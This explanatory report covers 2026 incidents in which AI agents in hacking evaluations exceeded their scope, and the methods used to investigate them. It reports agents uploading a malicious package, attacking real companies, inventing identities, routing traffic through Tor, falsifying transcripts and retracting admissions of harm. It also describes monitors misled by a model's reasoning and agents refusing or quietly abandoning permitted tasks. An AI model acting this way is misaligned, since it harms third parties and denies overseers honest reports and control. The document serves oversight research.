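In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model in a test. Claude's instructions had said that it had no internet access, and Anthropic thought this explained why Claude believed it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic instead named two recurring alignment issues: biased reasoning, in which Claude discounted evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of its task. Anthropic had the same transcripts of the first three incidents as in July, but by then it also had the results of its experiments.

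In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Researchers showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate instances of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs likely came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It treated the output as simulated in 72% and did not address the question in the rest. This gap probably exaggerates the model's bias towards treating outputs as simulated, because the separate instances had not read the instruction that there was no internet access. A model that trusts that instruction has a legitimate reason to interpret a realistic web page as part of the exercise. A fairer comparison would have kept the instruction and removed only the model's own earlier reasoning.

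Anthropic's resampling method, which restarts a model from partway through a transcript, avoids this difficulty because only one part of the context changes. In one experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the system was real. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted only because it thought the internet was simulated, those actions should have become rarer as it expressed more doubt. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, uploads by the original route fell to zero, although in 22% of continuations the model searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

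A similar experiment partly supported another model's stated reason. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often.

Anthropic also questioned the models directly by pausing a transcript and inserting a message. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. Anthropic used tools that attempt to translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output contained signs of a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. These tools can produce false explanations,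 and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more than resampling or the internal tools, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising, since the chain of thought was the source of the mistake in July and the resampling experiments provide the best evidence for correcting it. But resampling also has a weakness, because each continuation starts from a transcript that already contains the model's earlier behaviour. That earlier behaviour seems to have influenced Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

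The new experiments also undermined a more favourable finding. In July, Anthropic had found some encouragement in an internal research model that recognised it was attacking a real company and stopped unprompted. When researchers replayed the run from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. The July post had rightly warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

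A stated reason can mislead an automated monitor as well as a person. Anthropic found that its new reasoning-based monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### When an agent knew

AISI has been more cautious about its own incident. It could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional, and it described the evidence so far as mixed. The agent's task was to break into a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately connected it to the real internet. The agent invented false identities and covered up its earlier activity, but this does not settle what it believed. Such conduct suggests that the agent thought it was dealing with people it could deceive, though it might have done the same to a fictional maintainer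 in a fictional project.

There may also be no single moment when an agent comes to know something. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose back to about 40% after the software condensed the model's working context a second time. Nobody asked these questions during the incident, so the answers are indirect evidence of what the model believed then. If its belief did fluctuate like this, an evaluator who claims that an agent knew something needs to specify the step at which it knew.

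AISI's runs give somewhat more evidence about causes. In some, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. In others, the agent exceeded its scope even though it had the instructions it needed, so a seemingly impossible task cannot be the whole explanation.

### Anecdotes and the charge of scheming

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with those of a system's developers or users. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at AISI, compares research on scheming with the ape-language projects of the 1970s. In those projects, researchers who had grown attached to their animals reported striking single episodes as signs of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and concluded that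 Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research similarly relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, has weak theory, and describes systems in terms of human motives without first establishing that they have them.

The 2026 incidents revived the argument. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that talk of AI "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions that made the AISI incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, answered that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes, which suggests that the behaviour is not a quirk of one company's training. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,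 objected that people were conflating different failures. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment, for example, whereas AISI had enabled internet access on purpose.

One confirmed case is enough to show that an act occurred, so the complaint about anecdotes does little to weaken such claims. It applies much more to claims about character, such as the inference that newer models behave better because one of them stopped. Anthropic's resampling supplied the sort of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and the inference did not hold up. The recurrence that Hobbhahn points to is evidence of a general tendency to take forbidden shortcuts. It is weaker evidence of scheming, because all the agents had instructions to hack something and no investigator found one pursuing a goal beyond its task. The Hugging Face agents that falsified their transcripts come closest to scheming,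 since they meant to deceive. Whether they were scheming depends on whether the word covers an agent that cheats only to pass the test it was given.

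## Late findings and short review periods

In July, Anthropic gave an overconfident explanation of its first three incidents. In September, it attributed the overconfidence partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The July account was rushed even though it came about three months after the earliest incident, which dated from April.

Some findings arrive after the decision they should have informed, or after some of the evidence has gone. Others are rushed because reviewers had less time than their claims required. The obvious remedies conflict, since a deadline makes reviewers hurry and a longer review delays the result. But in some of the 2026 cases, most of the delay came before anyone had started a review, so reducing it would not have required reviewers to work faster.

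Turnaround is the time from the behaviour, or from the request for a review, to a usable finding. The wait for a published account of an incident has three parts: behaviour to detection, detection to a finding about what happened, and finding to publication. In the last part, the parties notify victims, check facts and agree on redactions.

### Dates of the 2026 incidents

| Case | Behaviour | Detection | Finding | Publication |
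|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | August | September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Earliest in April | 23 July | 24 July | 30 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Ended 13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Mid-August (METR's last visit) | 21 July (OpenAI); 26 August (METR) |
| AISI's incident | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July and the following days | August |

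In Anthropic's first three incidents, nearly all the delay came before detection. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest incident happened at least 84 days before the review began, which was at least 92% of the time between the incident and its public disclosure. The transcripts already existed, so a similar search at the beginning of June could have found that incident about seven weeks sooner without giving investigators less time.

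The January incident took even longer to find. Anthropic discovered it in August, at least six months later, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could have lost the evidence before discovering the incident.

Hugging Face detected the attack but did not know whose system was responsible, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Late detection also weakened the evidence, because OpenAI copied the message board only on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions, and METR could not rule out that the agents had altered it.

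A fault can take longest to detect when it is in the safeguard that should raise the alarm. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on a body of contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A filter that is switched off flags nothing, so someone has to check separately that it is running. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report of 14 August, about four months after the gap ended.

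### How AISI detected its incident

AISI detected the behaviour fastest, within about three days of it happening, but this was partly luck. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the Tor network. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

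Nobody had built a monitor to compare each of the agent's actions with the limits of the task. Such a monitor could have raised an alert when the agent created its first false identity. The security system reacted only because the agent used Tor, an unusual kind of traffic, to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so ordinary web traffic would have looked normal, and the alert might never have come if the agent had not used Tor.

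The alert concerned a single run. AISI found the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions by reviewing all 122. It is now introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Anthropic has tested similar monitors against its own incidents and found that they reliably caught the behaviour. This is encouraging, but a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test, because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

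### What late findings cost

Investigators may be unable to test a model after an incident. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted, restricting research access to it. METR could read what the agents had written, but it could not test its account of why they attacked with resampling experiments like those that overturned Anthropic's July explanation.

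A faster investigation might not have solved this problem. OpenAI had good reason to shut down a model that had just attacked another company, and would have had the same reason a week earlier. Supervised access to the deactivated model would probably have helped METR more than an earlier start.

A late finding can also come after the decision it was meant to inform. Anthropic has set a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe it had reached that point.

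METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic published its own report 30 days after 15 July, and METR's review followed 83 days later. METR's investigation inside the company lasted 11 weeks, which could account for nearly all of those 83 days.

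The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one new internal Anthropic model finished training in August or September and another in September or October. By the time METR gave its verdict on the July models, they were no longer the company's newest. Rodriguez points out that the problem gets worse as development accelerates, because there is less time to check each generation of models before it helps to build the next.

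Findings about capability go out of date particularly fast. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gave this as their reason for updating the International AI Safety Report between its yearly editions. They cite a study of the software and research tasks that the best systems could complete half the time. Between January and August 2025, the length of these tasks, measured by how long they take people, rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. A threefold rise in seven months is a doubling roughly every 4.4 months. At that rate, the length would grow by about 80% in 113 days, so even an accurate measurement published after that delay would be well out of date.

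It is unclear whether an earlier verdict from METR would have changed what Anthropic did. METR agreed that the risk was low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but doesn't seem dangerous, its developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic also already knew that its speed-up estimate was uncertain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at just under a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In the public version, Anthropic said only "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

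Anthropic could therefore have acted on the uncertainty in August, but the public did not learn of it until November. Even then, the company had not given its own answer. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis "in the coming weeks" of where Anthropic stood against its scaling policy.

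### Six days at OpenAI

METR's team investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July and wrote a first report. OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had put the datasets together and to run more experiments. They returned on 15 and 16 August to work with a fuller set of transcripts. METR based its findings on these six days at OpenAI and published them on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

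METR wrote its second report before it had complete data and stated in it that the transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI arranged the third visit to address that limitation. If METR had published after the two planned days, it would have relied on the smaller set of transcripts and reported several conclusions that it later revised. But OpenAI might have had less reason to look for the remaining data if METR had refused to write anything until the data were complete. The interim reports were private, so METR could correct them before the public relied on them.

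Staff time limited the review more than computing power did. OpenAI let METR's AI reviewers process 40 million tokens a minute at first, then 180 million, then 400 million. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, the AI reviewers could have read them all once in under three hours at the lowest rate and in about 16 minutes at the highest. Three people working for six days, even at twelve hours a day, would have about ten minutes per transcript, before any time for interviews or writing.

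The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which added to the reading. METR thinks it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without them, but says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

### What Anthropic's haste cost

Anthropic published its July findings a week after it began searching. It later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The January incident was among the transcripts this search missed, so Anthropic's hurry in July delayed that finding further.

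The organisations that Claude had attacked needed to know quickly. The two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and in some cases Claude had obtained their credentials. They could begin to repair the damage without knowing what Claude had believed about its surroundings. Anthropic could have told them and the public just as soon without settling the question of motive. The first account went wrong because it included a claim about motive, which took weeks of experiments to test, with claims that could be checked against a few genuine records.

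METR recommends a similar division of the work. According to The Decoder, it thinks a full investigation of an incident, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months, while a narrower first inquiry could sooner establish basic facts such as which models were involved and which safeguards were active. This works only if investigators limit the early report to claims they have had time to check.

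In its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR wanted to know whether any bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would soon slow the company's progress. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A shorter assessment might have ended with one of the views METR later abandoned. Even after 11 weeks, METR was not confident in the view it published.

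A review can take a long time to appear and still be limited in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers another part of the August report. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it appeared 67 days after the public version. The assessment with far deeper access took only 16 days longer. To judge how thorough a review was, readers need to know how many hours the reviewers worked and what material they examined.

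The document under review can also change before the reviewers finish. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the first version it received. Anthropic had sent a revised version on 3 March, so METR reviewed both and listed the differences between its two reviews. METR (2026) did much the same in May for part of Anthropic's February risk report. Conclusions about one version may not apply to the next, though revision during a review is often a good sign because the developer may be correcting faults that the reviewers found.

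### Testing before release

Evaluators who test a model before its release often know in advance that they will have little time. In 2024 METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models and could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. Small improvements to the software that ran the models had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A short test of this kind gives a lower limit on capability. It can establish that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but if the model fails, the evaluator may simply not have found the right setup in the time available.

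Long runs use up a fixed testing period quickly. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. An evaluator who must wait for one 34-hour run to end before improving the next can complete only seven rounds in ten days. Running a hundred in parallel would give her a better estimate of how often something happens, but she would still have only seven chances to learn from a failure and try again.

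Extra time alone would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents. They occurred in cybersecurity evaluations that the company regularly runs before releasing models, so it already had transcripts of the behaviour, but nobody recognised it at the time. Anthropic also says that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviours in these incidents, including an exercise with no solution in scope.

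Outside evaluators have no guaranteed minimum period for this work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that access for organisations like METR depends on company policies, while requirements for independent audits are slowly developing in state laws, agreements with the White House and Congress. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both must agree to any extension.

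Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Evaluators already inside a company do not have to negotiate entry after an incident, so they could start work sooner without shortening the review. Critics quoted by Mother Jones question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, and this access would not remove that dependence.

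## How much of the record people can read

METR's team could not have read most of the Hugging Face transcripts even with more time. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. If the 1,300 or so transcripts averaged one million tokens, which is a low assumption, reading them all once would take one person about 68,000 hours, or about 38 years of full-time work. Three investigators working six twelve-hour days have 216 hours in total, enough to read about four transcripts, or 0.3% of the text.

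These figures assume that people read a transcript as fast as ordinary prose. Readers can skip long stretches of program output, but they need longer for passages such as the agents' board messages, which METR found hard to interpret without a lot of context. Even if reading took a tenth of the estimated time, the team could have covered only about 3% of the text.

METR's AI reviewers wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which would take one person at least another 35 hours to read at 500 words a page. The investigators also read many board messages and parts of many transcripts, but an AI reviewer had usually chosen those parts.

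### What each way of choosing can support

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often something happens across the whole collection, because nobody chose its members for what they contained. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE, the main coordinator on the message board. The exact 95% interval is wide, from about 15% to 49%.

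Random samples are a poor way to find rare behaviour. Across all its transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking. If there were six, a random sample of 30 transcripts would have about a 13% chance of including at least one of them. Evaluators therefore have to search for such transcripts. A targeted search can establish that the behaviour exists, but the share of alarming transcripts in its results is a poor estimate of the share among all runs, because the search selects for alarming transcripts.

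Random and hand-picked transcripts are easily mixed up, as METR's early checks of 10 to 30 transcripts show. METR describes these transcripts as randomly sampled in its account of its methods, but according to a note on the deception check, an OpenAI researcher had already identified some of them as important. Suppose 10 of 30 transcripts are hand-picked and all 10 show deception, while 4 of the 20 random ones do. The combined rate is 47%, but the rate among the random ones is 20%. An evaluator who records how she chose each transcript can still separate the two groups. METR did not have complete records of this early work, and says it no longer recalls some of the other checks it ran.

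Findings are harder to interpret when people read only what a tool selects. In METR's later searches, an AI reviewer went through every transcript, listed the entries most relevant to a given behaviour and rated each from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, traced some back to the transcripts and wrote a report. Someone who reads only that report is relying on the tool for the claim that an act occurred. They can confirm this by opening the transcript, but to estimate how often the act occurs, they also need to know how many real cases the tool misses and how many of its flags are false.

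METR ran twelve of these searches on the full collection but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. Two covered large joint projects and the agents' team structures. This gap probably mattered little, because METR had also reconstructed the agents' collaboration by tracing messages. The third covered evasion of automated security checks, so METR's examples of evasion come from the smaller collection. METR read a fourth analysis quickly, on whether agents had hacked anyone else on the way to Hugging Face, and as far as it could tell, OpenAI was the only other major target. METR disclosed these limits for each search. Otherwise, readers could reasonably assume that people had studied the results of all twelve searches.

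Newer tools are designed to make better use of the reader's time. *Transect* (2026) describes software that turns a long transcript into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the original text. The reviewer still makes the judgement. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) sends a transcript to a person when AI judges disagree, when their confidence is low or when the evidence fits more than one interpretation. This is a sensible way to settle hard cases, but people will not see a transcript that all the judges confidently misread. An evaluator could address this by also having people read a small random sample of the transcripts on which the judges agreed.

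### AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts

Evaluators can learn a good deal about a large collection of transcripts without reading most of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers nine models from two developers. Each model attempted each of 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words, and at that length one person would need about 4,400 hours to read them all.

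The researchers began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. In these, one model, which they call B4, refused tasks by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting answers. Three other models gave up less openly. After an initial attempt, they declared the task impossible, summarised their progress or asked the user for help, although they had instructions to work without help.

The researchers then described the whole collection using counts of messages and tool calls. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. B4 had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The counts also confirmed a suspicion from the manual reading that two models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to "high".

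The researchers ran targeted checks on a subset of the transcripts. A keyword search found a standard refusal sentence in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from B5, the same developer's newest model. In 31% of B5's transcripts, it found a notice that the model had violated the developer's usage policy. An AI reviewer compared individual messages with statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". On unsolved tasks, the models B1, B2 and B3 made similar statements, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20–60% of their messages.

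The pass rates did not show any of this. AISI counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so refusals would hardly affect the score if they were spread evenly across tasks. A model that refused a random 30% of the time would almost never refuse the same task ten times in a row. But AISI also examined one failed attempt at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and in seven of these attempts B4 had barely used its programming tools. This suggests that its refusals were concentrated on certain tasks, in which case the score could seriously underestimate its ability. AISI says B4 might have had a much higher pass rate but did not rerun the tasks to find out.

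The study is convincing about B4 because reading, counting and keyword searches all pointed to the same fault. It is weaker on faults that would appear only in successful runs, such as an agent finding the answer by a forbidden shortcut, because the researchers read only failures. They also had no fixed procedure for choosing what to read and checked only a few of the AI reviewer's labels. Cost need not have limited them to a subset. Having the AI reviewer answer one question about each of 90 failed transcripts cost about £30, so covering all 6,390 transcripts would have cost roughly £2,100, and probably less because failed attempts tended to be the longest.

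A short summary can leave out a study's main finding even when the same organisation wrote both. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another triggered the policy detector in 30%. In the full study, both figures are for the same agent, B5. The summary also omits the much higher refusal rate of another agent, B4.

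### People judging an agent's work

A person who has the right transcript may still misjudge it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

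The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks, with the full record still available. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so part of the difference may be due to the tasks. Many participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to the process.

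In the third study, a new display linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant places in the record. Overall accuracy was 77% with this display and 73% with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The small gain came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

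The researchers wrote the new display's guidance by hand and made it follow the agent's account. If the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. An AI reviewer that accepts the agent's account would mislead people in much the same way. A human reviewer can guard against this by reading the original passage before the summary, at least for the most important claims.

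These were small studies of everyday tasks, and none of the agents was trying to deceive anyone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on human oversight of AI use artificial checking tasks. Unlike METR, the participants could also look up the answer themselves in a few minutes.

### Rare targets and long sessions

In the third study, half of the answers were wrong, but someone looking for a serious breach may read for days without seeing one. Experiments on visual search suggest that such rarity makes people more likely to miss a breach when one does appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes work by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained a target and 30% when only 1% did.

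Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated a searcher's ability to distinguish targets from other items, d′, from her criterion, c, which is how much evidence she requires before she reports a target. In the standard model, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

detection rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

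false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 detects 89% of targets and raises a false alarm on 11% of harmless items. If her criterion rises to 0.7, she detects only 71%, and her false alarms fall to about 3%. Her eyesight and skill are the same, but she misses nearly three times as many targets. Caruso and colleagues found a large shift of this kind when targets were rare, but no reliable change in d′. They found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists, so experience may not prevent the shift. Its size is less certain, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

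People also stop searching too early. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies indicate that radiologists never looked directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. Someone skimming a transcript of several million tokens is at least as likely to skip the crucial lines.

These results probably predict the direction of the effect in transcript review better than its size. Most participants searched images for seconds or minutes and knew what a target looked like. In many experiments they also learned after each image whether they had been right, which made the shift larger. Transcript reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. The effect also does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for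 rarer lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Reviewers can also classify too many passages as breaches. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and widened a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who has seen no real breach for hours might therefore start counting minor rule-breaking as a breach, or might skim past a real one.

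Long sessions are a separate problem. In classic vigilance experiments, people watched for brief, rare signals and detected fewer of them as the session went on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a medical image, by contrast, stays in view until the reader moves on. A transcript does too, so a tired reviewer can reread a passage. The rates of decline in those experiments are therefore a poor guide to how long a reviewer can work reliably.

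Rare-target errors are hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried increased detection. That remedy, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known test cases did no better than having a second person read the images. For transcripts, more false alarms are often acceptable, since a colleague can check a flagged passage in minutes. A tool that picks out suspicious passages may help for the same reason as the bursts, by making real cases more common in what people read, but its summaries may also lead them to accept its mistakes.

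### Agreement between reviewers

A second reader is useful only if both readers apply the same standard. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 transcripts but never the same one. They agree on 90% of the transcripts, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

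For *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), two experts independently scored 96 agent transcripts, and a third settled their disagreements. The reported kappas of 0.70 to 0.80 measure an AI judge's agreement with the settled scores. They do not show how often the two experts disagreed, so readers cannot use them to judge how much the scores depended on who scored the transcripts.

Reviewers may disagree because nobody has defined the behaviour precisely. For example, METR's low estimate of interest in transcript tampering came from stricter criteria than its high estimate. Standards can also shift during a review. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". During the second study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a valid answer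 to some of their questions and changed the scoring before analysing the results.

AISI concluded that its manual reading needed a stricter protocol, with rules for what to record and how to choose transcripts. Evaluators could test such a protocol by having two people independently label the same small random sample before anyone reads the rest. If their labels differ widely, the evaluators need to revise the definition of the label, because reading more transcripts will not fix it.

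## How reliable AI reviewers of transcripts are

AI reviewers answer questions about a transcript, such as whether the agent refused its task. UK AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for running these reviewers that can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. Each automated check is called a scanner. The ready-made scanners described in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* check for refusals, signs that a model knows it is under evaluation, and attempts to use tools that do not exist.

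Some scanners use no language model and only search for fixed text, such as the error message "command not found". *Transect*, which builds on Inspect Scout, separates structural scanners, which extract facts already in the record, from judged scanners, which use a model to classify behaviour. Structural scanners give the same count every time, while judged scanners can recognise behaviour that has no fixed wording. Someone has to measure how often a judged scanner is wrong.

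### From a question to a checked flag

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give an example of the procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. The paper pools the experience of AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR, Meridian Labs and others. They acknowledge that much of its advice comes from informal experiments.

The researchers had run agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden flag, and the scores were unexpectedly low. They read some of the failures and found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous". A keyword scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric defining four labels the reviewer could give: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding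 the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it).

A rubric also has to specify what the reviewer should not flag. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) presents a scanner that checks whether a model's answer agrees with its reasoning. The scanner's prompt includes an instruction to distinguish ideas the model only explored from conclusions it reached. Without that instruction, the reviewer might flag every model that considered several answers before choosing one.

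The software then sends the reviewer the rubric and the transcript. Evaluators often divide long transcripts into segments because language models tend to miss things in the middle of a long text. But a reviewer that sees only one segment at a time cannot detect when an agent's final report contradicts what the agent did in an earlier segment. In the refusal example, the researchers kept each transcript whole because an agent that refuses at the start may comply later.

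The reviewer returns a label, an explanation and references to the relevant messages. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for the explanation before the label, and for a citation with every claim, because reviewers sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. In early trials, some reviewers continued the hacking task instead of grading it.

People can check an AI reviewer by labelling a sample of transcripts and comparing their labels with the reviewer's. In one paper, a refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples, though refusals are fairly easy to detect. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, and its maximum is 1.) The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives this score for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it. The researcher also labelled the samples directly, although the paper's advice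 is that labellers should ideally not know the scanner's answers or the expected result.

While checking the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up by claiming the puzzle was unsolvable. Their definition of an indirect refusal had not mentioned this, so they added it and ran the scanner again. A reviewer can therefore agree almost perfectly with human labels that leave out part of the behaviour the evaluator cares about.

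### What CAISI's system found

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a similar system that CAISI built to look for cheating in its past evaluations. Three models reviewed each transcript. Each received a rubric of the known ways to cheat on the benchmark, an "other" category, and examples of what to include and exclude, along with the task's original score and intended solution. For every kind of cheating they found, the models gave a justification, message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases whose average confidence was at least 5.

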